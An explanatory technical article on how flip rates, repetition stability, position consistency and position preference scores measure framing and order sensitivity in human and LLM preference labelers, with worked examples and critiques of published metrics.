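# Measuring framing sensitivity in preference labelers with flip rates and consistency metrics

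## Preference labels, frames and flips

A preference label records which of two options a person or model, called the labeler, judged to be better. The options are usually pieces of text, such as two answers to one question, two summaries of one article, or two versions of a program.

Labelers sometimes change their answer when the options are swapped, the instruction is reworded without changing its meaning, or the same question is repeated. Several metrics count these changes. Repetition stability and the modal flip rate cover identical repeated questions, position consistency and the position preference score cover swapped options, and the paraphrase flip rate covers reworded instructions. These metrics all depend on a few definitions, and the literature uses some of the terms loosely, especially "flip".

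### Who labels, and what for

Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, describe how the labeling workforce has changed. The first general-purpose datasets relied on crowdworkers and volunteers, with limited quality control. Some later teams replaced them with a strong language model, while others kept people but trained and checked them more. More than 6,400 annotators labeled the over 40,000 pairs in Wang and colleagues' own dataset. The contractors required a relevant degree for science questions and work experience in software engineering for code. Three to five people independently rated each pair on a scale from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better". Each published label is the average of the three scores that agreed most.

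A large language model used as a labeler is called an LLM judge. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) gave such models a question with two answers and asked which was better. GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with each other. It also cost far less, which makes very large datasets possible. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) assembled 40 million pairs and trained on 26 million of them. People verified a small "gold" portion, which then guided the language models that labeled the rest. Labels can also come from ordinary users, who are harder to supervise than hired annotators. *Users as Annotators* (2025) describes a method that estimates how attentive each user is and keeps only the attentive users' labels.

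Developers use most of these labels to train reward models. A reward model assigns a numerical score r to a response, and developers train a chatbot to produce responses that score highly. Scores are usually linked to labels by the Bradley–Terry model, which sets the probability that X beats Y to σ(r(X) − r(Y)), where σ is the logistic function. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a lead of one point gives about 0.73. Training the reward model adjusts its scores to make the observed labels as likely as possible.

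Ranking systems use the same mathematics but rate each AI model instead of scoring each text. According to Arena's *FAQ*, visitors to the public site compare answers from two anonymous models, and the site uses their votes to compute a Bradley–Terry ranking. Votes cast after the site reveals the models' names do not count.

Both uses treat a label as evidence about which option is better, but a label may partly reflect how the options were presented. Liu and colleagues randomize the order of the two responses in their prompts. This keeps a tendency to pick the first response from systematically favoring either option, but the tendency still causes errors in individual labels.

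### What counts as a frame

The vocabulary for this problem comes from economics. In the standard theory, a choice function takes a set of alternatives A and returns the chosen one. Salant and Rubinstein (2008), in *(A, f)*, replaced the set with a pair, the alternatives A and a frame f, so that the same alternatives can yield different choices under different frames. They define a frame as "observable information that is irrelevant in the rational assessment of the alternatives" but still affects the choice. Examples include the order of names on a ballot and a website's preselected product. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, independently developed much the same notation. They call the frame an ancillary condition, and a choice reversal occurs when the same set of alternatives produces different choices under two such conditions.

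For measurement, a frame is any feature of how a choice is presented that should not change which option is better, whether or not it affects anyone's answer. If a frame had to affect answers, option order would not count as a frame for a labeler that ignores it, and nobody could report a framing effect of zero.

The harder question is which features belong to the option and which belong to the frame. Bernheim and Rangel point out that if every circumstance of a decision counted as part of the options, each option would occur in only one decision and no two choices could ever conflict. They suggest asking whether a feature belongs to the experience of the thing chosen or to the act of choosing. A car's color is part of the experience of the car, whoever picks it. The slot in which an answer appeared, first or second, is part of the frame because the user who finally reads the answer never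 learns its slot. Length belongs to the answer, since a long answer is long for every reader, so an unreasonable preference for long answers is a different fault from framing sensitivity.

Salant and Rubinstein caution that information that looks like a frame may be relevant to the choice, as when a matchmaker picks different men for different women. Likewise, the instructions "Which answer is more thorough?" and "Which answer is more concise?" ought to produce different labels. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) had a similar problem in *JudgeSense*. They had to withdraw the first release of their benchmark, partly because one of its instructions inverted the meaning of the answers, which inflated the measured disagreement of every judge they tested.

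Order and instruction wording are the two frames that researchers examine most. Both can change the moral judgments of humans and language models, as *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) notes in explaining why it presented every pair in both orders. Order is the cleaner case because swapping two options leaves their wording unchanged. For wording, Bellibatlu and colleagues pair instructions such as "Is this statement factually correct? Answer YES or NO only." and "Is the following statement accurate? Answer with one word: YES or NO." Their benchmark treats its two-option tasks the same way. The team's automated checks (same permitted answers, same direction, same subject vocabulary) can't settle whether two phrasings call for the same judgment, which is a matter of judgment too.

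### Slot and option

Suppose a user asks why bread goes stale. Option X explains the chemistry of starch, and option Y gives a shorter explanation with advice on storage. The labeler sees X in slot A and Y in slot B, and answers "A", so it prefers X. The experimenter then swaps the two options. If the labeler answers "A" again, its preference has changed to Y even though the letter is the same. If it answers "B", it still prefers X.

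| Answer with X first | Answer with Y first | Options preferred | Flip? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | X, then Y | yes |
| A | B | X both times | no |
| B | A | Y both times | no |
| B | B | Y, then X | yes |

A flip is a change in which option the labeler prefers when asked twice about the same pair. *Will the Judge Flip?* (Shaik, Villuri and Doboli, 2026) defines a position flip this way, translating each verdict from a letter back to the response it refers to before comparing. Software that compares the raw letters instead gets the answer backwards. *Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2024) calls the pattern in the top row primacy and the one in the bottom row recency. Zheng and colleagues give a real example of primacy, in which GPT-4 preferred GPT-3.5's answer to that of another model, Vicuna, when GPT-3.5's came first, and preferred Vicuna's after the swap.

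Confusing the two can also spoil a benchmark. The withdrawn version of *JudgeSense* put the correct answer first in every two-option item, so a judge that always answered "A" was indistinguishable from a perfect one.

Some designs allow a tie as a third answer, which requires a rule for whether a change from X to "tie" counts as a flip. The worked cases here assume a forced choice.

### One label is one draw

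A language model assigns probabilities to the possible next pieces of text and, in ordinary use, samples from them, so it may give different answers to the same question. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) therefore defines a judgment as a random mapping from a question, two responses, an instruction and a group of settings to a verdict.

Each preference label is a sample from a choice probability, the chance that a labeler picks a given option under a fixed frame. Let p be the chance of picking X under one frame, such as X listed first, and q the chance of picking X under another, such as Y listed first. If p is 0.7, the labeler picks X seven times in ten on average, but a single label is not enough to recover that number. Asking repeatedly under the same frame gives an estimate. Yagubyan's main experiment asked about each pair 50 times but randomized the order of the responses, so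 the spread of those verdicts mixes two choice probabilities, one for each order.

Having the same person label a pair repeatedly is awkward because people remember their earlier answers. Five annotators can each label the pair once instead, but the share who prefer one response then describes the group, and it can be 60% even if each annotator would always give the same label.

Experimenters can also turn off sampling so that a model always returns its most likely answer, which makes its choice probability 0 or 1 (apart from small technical variations). This simplifies the measurement but hides how much the model's internal probabilities change. The label flips if a swap lowers the internal probability for X from 0.51 to 0.49, but not if it lowers it from 0.99 to 0.55.

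### Three meanings of "frame dependence"

People who call a labeler frame-dependent may mean that an answer flipped, that a choice probability shifted, or that the majority answer reversed, and each claim requires different evidence.

An answer flip is the easiest kind of flip to observe but the weakest evidence of framing sensitivity. A labeler with p = q = 0.7 is unaffected by order, yet its answers to the two orders will disagree 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). A flip is stronger evidence when the labeler rarely changes its answer to an identical query. With sampling switched off, Shaik and colleagues repeated 100 pairs in the same order and saw no verdict change in any of four small models. Swapping the order changed between 19 and 47 verdicts, depending on the model, and those changes are hard to attribute to chance. The image-editing judges in *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (2026)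 are less consistent. One of them reversed 60.9% of its verdicts after a swap, but also 10.5% when given the identical query again.

A probability shift is a difference between p and q. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) gave several model families two logically equivalent versions of a choice and collected 1,640 responses to each. The share choosing option B was 4.3% under one version and 68.8% under the other. These shares pool different models, so they aren't the choice probabilities of any one model, but random variation could not plausibly produce a gap that large.

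A majority reversal is narrower. It requires p and q to fall on opposite sides of one half, so that the labeler's more frequent answer changes. The swing just described crosses that line, and many shifts do not: a fall from 0.9 to 0.6 leaves the majority where it was, whereas a much smaller one from 0.55 to 0.45 reverses it. *When Expert Disagreement Hurts* (2026) shows the gap between a flipped answer and a reversed majority inside a model. Its subjects could revise a yes-or-no answer after meeting disagreement. In one condition, 63.2% of the reversals by Llama-3.1-8B occurred although the model's underlying score still favored the original answer. (Someone else's disagreement may be real evidence, so this is an analogy to framing and no more.)

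A majority outcome is also an estimate. Yagubyan asked two judges ten questions under two equivalent instructions, 20 times for each combination, and found that the majority outcome changed in 25% of cases. Some of these changes could be due to chance. A labeler that chooses each option with probability one half will produce opposite majorities in two batches of 20 about 34% of the time, even with no frame effect. The risk is negligible for pairs with a clear favorite.

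### Four imaginary labelers

Real labelers have several faults at once, so it helps to have some labelers whose faults are known exactly. In the example pair, X is moderately better than Y.

| Labeler | Chance of picking X when X is first (p) | Chance of picking X when Y is first (q) |
|---|---|---|
| The coin | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The first-slot labeler | 1 | 0 |
| The leaning labeler | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| The noisy labeler | 0.7 | 0.7 |

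The coin answers at random. The first-slot labeler always answers "A", regardless of the options. The leaning labeler is careful and usually right but slightly favors the option shown first. The noisy labeler prefers X but doesn't choose it consistently, and it favors neither slot.

Some published results resemble the two labelers in the middle of the table. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) found that judges from the Gemma model family picked different winners in the two orders on 78.8% of pairs. If slot-following were the only cause, these judges would be choosing the first response about 88% of the time, which is close to the first-slot labeler. Like the leaning labeler, the human labels for code in *HelpSteer3-Preference* favor the first response, by an average of 0.128 points on a scale from −3 to 3, although Wang and colleagues note that uneven placement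 of the competing models could also produce this.

When each imaginary labeler is asked once in each order, the first-slot labeler flips every time, the coin half the time, the noisy labeler 42% of the time and the leaning labeler 26% of the time. Of the last two, only the leaning labeler's choice depends on the order, yet it flips less often.

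## Repetition stability and flip rates on identical prompts

The noisy labeler would still flip 42% of the time if X stayed in the first slot both times. To measure how much of a real labeler's flipping comes from this noise, researchers send it the same prompt repeatedly and count how often the answer changes. They count in two different ways and call both the "flip rate".

### Two quantities with one name

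Suppose a judge answers either X or Y and picks X with probability p each time it sees a particular prompt. Yagubyan defines the flip rate as the share of answers that differ from the most frequent one. This modal flip rate approaches min(p, 1 − p) over many trials. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, instead takes the share of all pairs of runs that disagree, or the repeat disagreement. Two runs can disagree as X then Y or Y then X, each with probability p(1 − p), so the repeat disagreement is 2p(1 − p).

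| Chance of picking X (p) | Modal flip rate | Repeat disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1% | 2% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 18% |
| 0.7 | 30% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% |

The modal flip rate estimates the fraction of labels that differ from the labeler's usual answer. Repeat disagreement estimates the fraction that would change if someone collected all the labels again. For a labeler that rarely departs from its usual answer, repeat disagreement is nearly twice the modal flip rate, because either the first or the second label can be the unusual one.

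It is easy to mix them up. Yagubyan reports a mean modal flip rate of 13.6% and concludes that roughly one in seven evaluations would change on a rerun, which is a claim about repeat disagreement. The paper lists the rate for each question, so anyone can convert it question by question, and the result is at least 18% for both judges, or more than one in six. (The conversion needs the individual rates. Putting the 13.6% average into the formula gives 23.5%, which is too high because a minority of questions do most of the flipping.)

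Shi and colleagues report the same information the other way up. Their repetition stability takes, for each prompt, the share of trials that returned the most frequent answer, and averages those shares over all prompts:

RS = (1/N) Σⱼ maxₖ(cⱼₖ) / nⱼ

Here N is the number of prompts, nⱼ is the number of trials on prompt j, and cⱼₖ is how many of those trials returned answer k. Repetition stability is one minus the average modal flip rate, so Yagubyan's average of 13.6% gives a stability of 0.864.

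### The small-sample floor

A perfectly steady labeler has a repetition stability of 1. A labeler that answers at random still has a stability above 0, and well above 0 when there are few trials.

Suppose a fair coin labels each prompt three times, with two options. All three answers agree a quarter of the time, for a share of 1. Otherwise they split two to one, for a share of 2/3. The average is 1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 2/3 = 0.75. If a tie is also allowed and all three answers are equally likely, the answers all agree 1/9 of the time, split two to one 2/3 of the time, and all differ 2/9 of the time. The average is then 1/9 + 4/9 + 2/27, or about 0.63. The floor falls as the number of trials grows, but slowly:

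| Trials per prompt | Random labeler, two options | Random labeler, three options |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| 50 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| No limit | 0.50 | 0.33 |

Repeat disagreement does not have this problem, because its expected value, averaged over run pairs, is 2p(1 − p) for any number of runs above one. With three runs, the coin above splits two to one in three-quarters of cases, and two of the three run pairs then disagree, so the expected disagreement is 50%.

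The floor matters for reading the results of Shi and colleagues, who ran three trials per prompt. They left sampling on, at a temperature of 1. (A temperature of 0 turns it off.) The team found that capable judges generally scored above 0.85, with the best above 0.95, and concluded that their position bias was not a product of random variation. With three trials and two options, though, every two-to-one split puts one answer in three out of line and makes two run pairs in three disagree, so repeat disagreement is exactly twice the shortfall from 1. A stability of 0.85 therefore means that two identical askings disagree 30% of the time. At 0.95 the figure is 10%. The conclusion is reasonable for GPT-4, which scored 0.97 on both benchmarks, but 0.85 is less than halfway from a coin to a perfect score. (Unusable answers also lower the score. The smallest judge, Llama-3.1-8B, got the coin's 0.75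 on one benchmark, but a quarter of its answers there were invalid.)

Some papers report the share of prompts on which all runs agree, which can also be converted to repeat disagreement. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), Qwen 3 was the most reliable judge on a set of chatbot questions, but it returned the same judgment in all three runs in only 61.3% of cases. At least two of the three pairs of runs disagree in each of the other cases, so repeat disagreement was at least two thirds of 38.7%, or about 26%.

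### Fifty trials with sampling on

Yagubyan's study ran far more trials per prompt than most. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, judged pairs of answers to 29 questions in ten categories, from writing to mathematics. GPT-4o-mini wrote one answer in each pair and GPT-4o wrote the other. The answers were close in quality by design, and averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of ten when the judges scored them separately. The judges then compared each pair 50 times at temperature 1, answering A, B or tie.

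The two judges' mean modal flip rates were 13.3% and 13.9%, but the medians were only 4% and 6%. Each judge gave the same answer nearly every time on most questions, but its flip rate exceeded 20% on eight of the 29 (28%). GPT-4o-mini's four least stable questions had rates of 44% to 46%, close to the 44% that a fair coin averages over 50 trials. The two judges were often unstable on different questions. On ethics questions, GPT-4o-mini had a flip rate of 0% and GPT-4.1-mini averaged 27%, though that category has only two questions.

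One question had a modal flip rate of 56%, which Yagubyan describes as worse than a fair 50/50 split. "Tie" was its most frequent verdict, with 44% of trials, and A and B shared the rest. The modal flip rate can reach two-thirds with three possible verdicts, but it cannot exceed 50% with two, because the most frequent verdict then has at least half the trials.

Yagubyan then repeated the comparisons at temperature zero, ten times per question. The mean rate fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini, and one question still reached 50%.

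Yagubyan also estimated how many votes a reliable majority needs by drawing random subsets of the 50 trials and checking how often the subset's majority matched the majority of all 50. One vote matched in 86.6% of cases, which is 100% minus the modal flip rate. Three votes matched in about 90% of cases and eleven in 95%. These are averages over easy and hard questions. For the 15 questions with flip rates of 10% or more, reaching 90% took 15 votes, and even 50 votes did not reach 95%. A single recommended number of votes is misleading because the number needed depends on how consistently the judge answers each question. If a judge picks X with probability 0.9, three votes produce a majority for X 97% of the time. If it picks X with probability 0.6, eleven votes do so only 75% of the time. For a question that is close to a coin flip, the majority of 50 is itself partly luck, so matching it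 is a weak standard.

One limitation of the flip rates is that the answers appeared in random order, which mixes any effect of order into the rate. A judge that always picked the first answer would be perfectly repeatable with the order fixed, but its preferred answer would change about half the time when the order was random. Milder biases have a smaller effect. The leaning labeler has a modal flip rate of 10% when X is first and 20% when Y is first, and mixing the orders gives the average, 15%. For this metric, randomizing the order adds flips only on questions where the order reverses the judge's majority answer. The temperature-zero results have the same problem if the order varied there too, as the description of the experiment suggests. Yagubyan attributes the remaining flips to technical variation in OpenAI's service, but a judge that always gave the same output for the same prompt,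 and picked by slot on some questions, would produce the same pattern, including a question with a 50% flip rate.

The meaning of the letter A is also unclear. One table defines A as the response shown first, while the paper's limitations section identifies Response A as GPT-4o-mini's answer. Because the order was random, it can't be both. The data fit the second reading better. If A meant the first slot, a judge with a firm preference for one answer would return A in about half its trials, so the clearest questions would have the highest flip rates. They have the lowest, with knowledge questions under 5%. But if A means GPT-4o-mini's answer, the paper's main evidence of position bias, that A won the majority on 72% of questions when GPT-4o-mini was the judge, would not be evidence of position bias. It would mean that GPT-4o-mini usually preferred its own answer. Yagubyan mentions self-preference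 as a possible partial explanation.

### Ten runs at temperature zero

Ayyagari tested four judges on Google's cloud platform, all at temperature zero and with fixed model versions. Ten AI models had answered the questions in two public benchmarks, Arena-Hard (500 questions) and AlpacaEval 2 (805 questions). The judges compared each answer with a fixed reference answer and returned A, B or tie, which makes 5,000 comparisons on Arena-Hard and 8,050 on AlpacaEval 2. Ayyagari planned for every judge to make each comparison ten times. The reference answer always came first, so the runs repeated the same prompt.

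Ayyagari expresses the overall rate of repeat disagreement as the product of two factors. The waver fraction is the share of comparisons on which the judge changed its verdict at least once. The conditional intensity is the average repeat disagreement among those comparisons.

| Judge | Repeat disagreement, Arena-Hard | Waver fraction, Arena-Hard | Conditional intensity, Arena-Hard | Repeat disagreement, AlpacaEval 2 |
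|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | about 0.4% | 34.0% | 0.24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | about 9% | 39.8% | run not completed |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 12.5% | 39.6% | 5.29% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | about 14% | 37.8% | 9.71% |

The overall rates differ by a factor of about 40, and almost all of that difference comes from the waver fraction. The intensities are nearly the same for every judge, partly because of arithmetic. Ten runs form 45 pairs. If one run differs from the other nine, 9 of the 45 pairs disagree, so the lowest possible intensity is 20%. An even split gives 25/45, or 56%. If every split from 9–1 to 1–9 were equally common, the average would be 40.7%, close to the judges' actual intensities. With five runs the same calculation gives 50%, so intensities from studies with different numbers of runs are not comparable.

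The waver fraction also depends on the number of runs. A labeler with p = 0.9 changes its answer at least once in 27% of three-run tests and in 65% of ten-run tests. Its repeat disagreement averages 18% in both, so repeat disagreement is the better metric for comparing studies.

Overall results were much steadier than individual verdicts. With every judge, no model went from winning to losing overall against the reference answer across the ten runs, and the top-ranked model never changed. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge, the sets of top three and top five models were also identical every time. Rankings further down were less stable. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge, the set of top three models on Arena-Hard differed in at least half of the run pairs. Averages hold up because the changes mostly cancel. In a similar experiment, *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) found that 105 of about 500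 questions changed outcome between two identical runs, 56 in favor of one model and 49 in favor of the other, and the total score moved by about one point out of 100. This canceling doesn't help when the verdicts are used as preference labels, because a reward model learns from each label separately.

Ayyagari treats stability as a property of the judge, but the study's pilot gives some reason to doubt this. In the pilot, Claude Haiku 4.5 compared two Gemini versions' answers to 80 Arena-Hard questions, and its repeat disagreement was about 2.9%, more than 20 times its rate in the main study. The two experiments differed in their questions, opposing answers and ways of collecting the verdict, any of which could explain the gap. Ayyagari also did not prevent caching, in which cloud providers sometimes store the answer to a prompt and return it when the same prompt arrives again. The true disagreement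 rates may therefore be higher than the measured ones, and by different amounts for different judges.

In a small test of position, also part of the pilot, two judges saw the 80 pairs in both orders, ten times each. Haiku's repeat disagreement was 2.86% in one order and 2.89% in the other, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's was 6.2% and 7.6%. The same model won overall in every run in both orders. Ayyagari's conclusion that position bias is ruled out for this pair of models is too strong. Repeat disagreement within each order can't reveal a position effect, because a labeler that always picks the first response has a rate of zero in both. The stable overall winner does rule out a bias large enough to outweigh the difference between the two models, but that difference was probably easy to see because one model was a smaller, cheaper version of the other. Ayyagari acknowledges that a clear quality difference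 could hide an effect on closer pairs.

Other measurements at temperature zero vary widely. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) ran 16 judges three to five times on each item. Average test–retest reliability, which measures a judge's agreement with itself, was 0.943 on one benchmark and 0.911 on a harder one. A judge can score high on this measure and still show a large framing effect. Qwen 3 8B, one of the most repeatable judges, scored 0.992 but had the strongest position bias of all 21 models in the study, with a share of first-slot choices 19 percentage points from 50%.

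Yorke found far more instability than Ayyagari. A pinned version of GPT-4.1 at temperature zero changed 21.2% of its outcomes between identical runs. Yorke suggests several possible reasons for the difference. The two models being compared were nearly equal in strength, so many questions were close calls. Each outcome also combines two verdicts, one for each order of the answers, and a tie in one order plus a slight preference in the other counts as a win. Treating those cases as ties lowers the rate only to 19.3%, though. The output format may matter most, since setups that asked for the verdict alone were much more repeatable. In the main setup, most changes were into or out of a tie, and the winner reversed on only 2.0% of questions.

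### Why temperature zero does not guarantee identical answers

Much of the variation in ordinary use comes from sampling. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) reports that setting the temperature to zero, which turns sampling off, removed between 38% and 100% of a judge's run-to-run variance in an experiment with essay scores. A flip rate therefore describes a judge at a particular temperature.

The remaining variation has a numerical cause that researchers have demonstrated on at least one model. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of a long addition affects the result. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because rounding loses the 0.1, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A language model performs many additions to compute the probability of each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). *LLM-42*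 (2026) explains that a server saves time by processing requests that arrive together as one batch, and that the software divides up the additions differently depending on the size of the batch. The same prompt can therefore produce slightly different probabilities when the server is busy than when it is quiet. This usually doesn't change the text, but *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) notes that if two tokens are almost equally likely, a change in the last digit can alter which one ranks first.

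The clearest test is in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines. The researchers asked a Qwen model to describe the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 texts were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 placed his birth in "Queens, New York" and eight in "New York City". When the researchers replaced the parts of the software that depended on batch size, all 1,000 texts came out the same. Removing the suspected cause eliminated the variation, which is much stronger evidence than a correlation. The test also counts against the common explanation that results vary with which of a chip's many parallel processors finishes first. Thinking Machines also found that the same matrix multiplication on the same chip gave exactly the same result 1,000 times in a row. The modified software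 was slower, taking 42 seconds in a speed test for work that normally took 26.

Outputs can also change without batching. In *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026), every request ran alone, so other users' traffic could not affect it. Outputs still changed when the server reused stored calculations from an earlier prompt with the same opening, because this reuse also changes how the additions are grouped. Sending a judge the same prompt ten times in a row is likely to trigger such reuse.

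None of these experiments examined the commercial judges in the flip-rate studies. Ayyagari could observe only those judges' answers, and offers three hypotheses for why they vary: batch size, differences between the chips that handle different requests, and mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only some parts of the model and other users' requests may influence which parts. Results from local machines are consistent with shared servers being the cause. Yorke cites work in which locally run judges did not vary at temperature zero, and the four small models that Shaik and colleagues tested did not either.

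The explanation for how a tiny numerical difference changes a verdict is also partly conjecture. The verdict may be nearly a tie. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) supports this, reporting that across several chips and batch sizes, token probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 varied noticeably from run to run, while those near 0 or 1 barely moved. In Yorke's experiment, an identical rerun changed 43.4% of outcomes that had been exact ties but only about 5% of those with the widest margins. Alternatively, the judge's written reasoning may diverge first, as the Feynman texts did, and lead to a different conclusion. Judges that explain themselves before answering would then have more chances to reach a different verdict. Yorke's results are consistent with this. Rerunning the setups that asked for reasoning first changed between 17.7% and 21.2% of outcomes, compared with 2.0% to 7.0% for setups that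 asked only for the verdict. However, some of the verdict-only setups also dropped other instructions, and Yorke attributes the difference to all the changes together.

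## Position consistency and position preference scores

Repeating an identical prompt shows how much a labeler's answers vary on their own. To test whether order also matters, researchers show each pair twice, swapping the options the second time, and summarize the answers with two metrics. Position consistency is the share of pairs on which the labeler prefers the same option in both orders. A position preference score is a signed number that shows which slot the labeler favors and how strongly. This separate score is needed because a labeler that always picks the first slot has the same position consistency as one that always picks the second. A labeler that changes its preference on every pair can still have a position preference score of zero.

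### Position consistency

The experimenter shows each pair in both orders and checks whether the two answers name the same option, not the same slot. The metric is the share of pairs that pass:

PC = (1/n) Σⱼ sⱼ

Here n is the number of pairs, and sⱼ is 1 if the labeler prefers the same option both times on pair j and 0 otherwise. If the labeler can give only two answers, 1 − PC is the share of pairs on which its preference flips.

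A labeler that always picks the better option scores 1, the first-slot labeler scores 0, and the coin averages 0.5. In general, a labeler that picks X with probability p when X is first and q when Y is first gives matching answers with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). This probability is 0.74 for the leaning labeler and 0.58 for the noisy labeler. Noise lowers position consistency, as order effects do.

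If order has no effect, p equals q and the formula becomes p² + (1 − p)², which is never below 0.5. Noise alone therefore cannot explain a position consistency clearly below 0.5, so a two-answer labeler with such a score must be responding to the order on at least some pairs. A high score does not rule out other biases, since a labeler that always prefers the longer answer has a position consistency of 1.

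If the labeler may also answer "tie", the two orders can produce nine combinations of answers. Three are consistent (X twice, Y twice, tie twice), two are full reversals, and four combine a tie with a preference. *FiRE* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a study of LLM judges that compare translations, treats only the first three as consistent. Under that rule, a labeler that chooses among the three answers at random scores 1/3, and one that always answers "tie" scores 1 without ever expressing a preference.

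Researchers also need a rule for answers that contain no readable verdict. Gao and colleagues ask the judge again until it gives one. Shi and colleagues divide by the number of valid evaluations only. So do Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *PRIMEAPE*, a multilingual test of LLM judges, but they also publish the share of pairs with valid verdicts in both orders. That share matters. In Shi and colleagues' results, Gemini 1.5 Flash failed to give a usable answer 96% of the time on one benchmark, yet its position consistency there is 0.92, the highest of any judge. Its repetition stability on the same benchmark is 0.04, because that metric counted the failures against it. (The team marks the row as unusable.)

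### Scores with a direction

The simplest directional score is the share of answers that pick the first slot when the labeler sees every pair in both orders. In *LLM Comparative Assessment*, Liusie, Manakul and Gales (2023) used it to test small open models. Each option appears first as often as second, so a labeler unaffected by order picks the first slot half the time. With only one order, a share above one half could mean that the better options came first more often. Norman and colleagues define their position bias score as the distance of this share from one half, so it doesn't show which slot the labeler favors.

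Other researchers count primacy pairs (first slot chosen both times) and recency pairs (second slot both times) instead of single answers. Some studies divide these counts by the total number of pairs, and others by the number of inconsistent pairs. Shi and colleagues criticize both methods, arguing that the first depends on dataset size and the second ignores consistent pairs. Under the second method, a labeler with two primacy pairs and 998 consistent pairs gets the same 100% primacy rate as the first-slot labeler.

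Their alternative, the preference fairness score or PF, multiplies each count by its share of the inconsistent pairs. If R is the number of recency pairs and P the number of primacy pairs, then:

PF_raw = R × R/(R + P) − P × P/(R + P)

The rescaled score is −1 if every pair was a primacy pair and +1 if every pair was a recency pair.

This formula is simpler than it looks. The raw score equals (R² − P²)/(R + P), which is R − P. Its lowest possible value is −n and its highest is n, so the rescaled score is 2 × (R − P + n)/(2n) − 1, which gives:

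PF = (R − P)/n

The weights cancel, so PF equals R/n − P/n, the difference between the two simple shares that Shi and colleagues wanted to improve on. With two permitted answers, PF also equals the second-slot share minus the first-slot share. A consistent pair contributes one choice of each slot, a primacy pair two choices of the first slot, and a recency pair two of the second. The 2n answers therefore include 2(R − P) more second-slot than first-slot choices, a difference in share of (R − P)/n.

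Mikhailov and colleagues' position score gives each answer +1 for choosing the first slot, −1 for the second and 0 for a tie, then averages over all answers. Without ties, it equals PF with the opposite sign, so readers of one paper can easily misread the other.

| Score | Ignores order | Always first | Always second |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-slot share (Liusie and colleagues) | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Distance from one half (Norman and colleagues) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
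| PF (Shi and colleagues) | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| Position score (Mikhailov and colleagues) | 0 | +1 | −1 |

If there are no ties, a first-slot share of 0.6, a distance of 0.1, a PF of −0.2 and a position score of +0.2 all describe the same behavior. A change from "first slot" to "tie" moves the position score half as far as a full reversal. PF needs an explicit rule for pairs that include a tie.

Unlike position consistency, PF is not biased by noise, though more noise makes the estimate less precise. On a single pair, the chance of a recency result is q(1 − p) and the chance of a primacy result is p(1 − q), so the expected PF is q − p, the probability shift between the two orders. The noisy labeler has an expected PF of 0, and the leaning labeler has an expected PF of −0.1.

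### Why the plot looks like an arrow

Shi and colleagues plot PF against position consistency, and the points form a right-pointing arrow. PF varies widely above and below zero among judges with low consistency, and the spread narrows to 0 at perfect consistency. They describe this as a trend toward fairer judgments as consistency increases, and say it supports their definition of PF.

The arithmetic alone would produce the arrow. The difference between R and P can't exceed their sum, and their sum is the number of inconsistent pairs, so:

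|PF| ≤ 1 − PC

The absolute value of PF cannot exceed 1 minus position consistency (PC), so a judge with a PC of 0.9 must have a PF between −0.1 and 0.1. This limit would hold even for invented answers. The paper gives pairwise results for 22 judges on two benchmarks, and all 44 pairs of PC and PF scores fall within the limit. Llama 4 Scout is exactly at the limit on one benchmark, with a PC of 0.12 and a PF of 0.88.

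The ratio |PF|/(1 − PC) shows where a judge falls inside the arrow. It measures how one-sided the judge's flips are, from 0 if they balance to 1 if they all favor the same slot. The ratio is 0.75/0.77, or 97%, for Claude 3 Haiku on the same benchmark, and 0.02/0.18, or 11%, for GPT-4 on the other benchmark. GPT-4 flips less often and, unlike Haiku's, most of its flips come from noise or from leans in opposite directions.

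### How opposite leans cancel

Imagine a labeler that always picks the first slot on questions about writing and always picks the second on questions about code. On a test with equal numbers of each, it flips on every pair, but its position preference score is zero:

| Labeler | Position consistency | First-slot share | PF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Noisy | 0.58 | 0.5 | 0 |
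| Leaning | 0.74 | 0.55 | −0.1 |
| First-slot | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| First slot on writing, second on code | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

Real judges can have a score near zero for the same reason. In Mikhailov and colleagues' results, Qwen3-32B has a position score of −0.01, almost the same as Claude Sonnet 4's 0.00. But Claude Sonnet 4 kept its verdict after a swap on 87.4% of pairs, and Qwen3-32B on only 68.1%. Qwen3-32B chose the first slot both times on 4.9% of pairs and the second both times on 5.7%, and on the remaining 21.3% it switched between a tie and a preference. These results could come from opposite position preferences on different pairs or from noise. The study collected only one answer per prompt, which isn't enough to distinguish the two.

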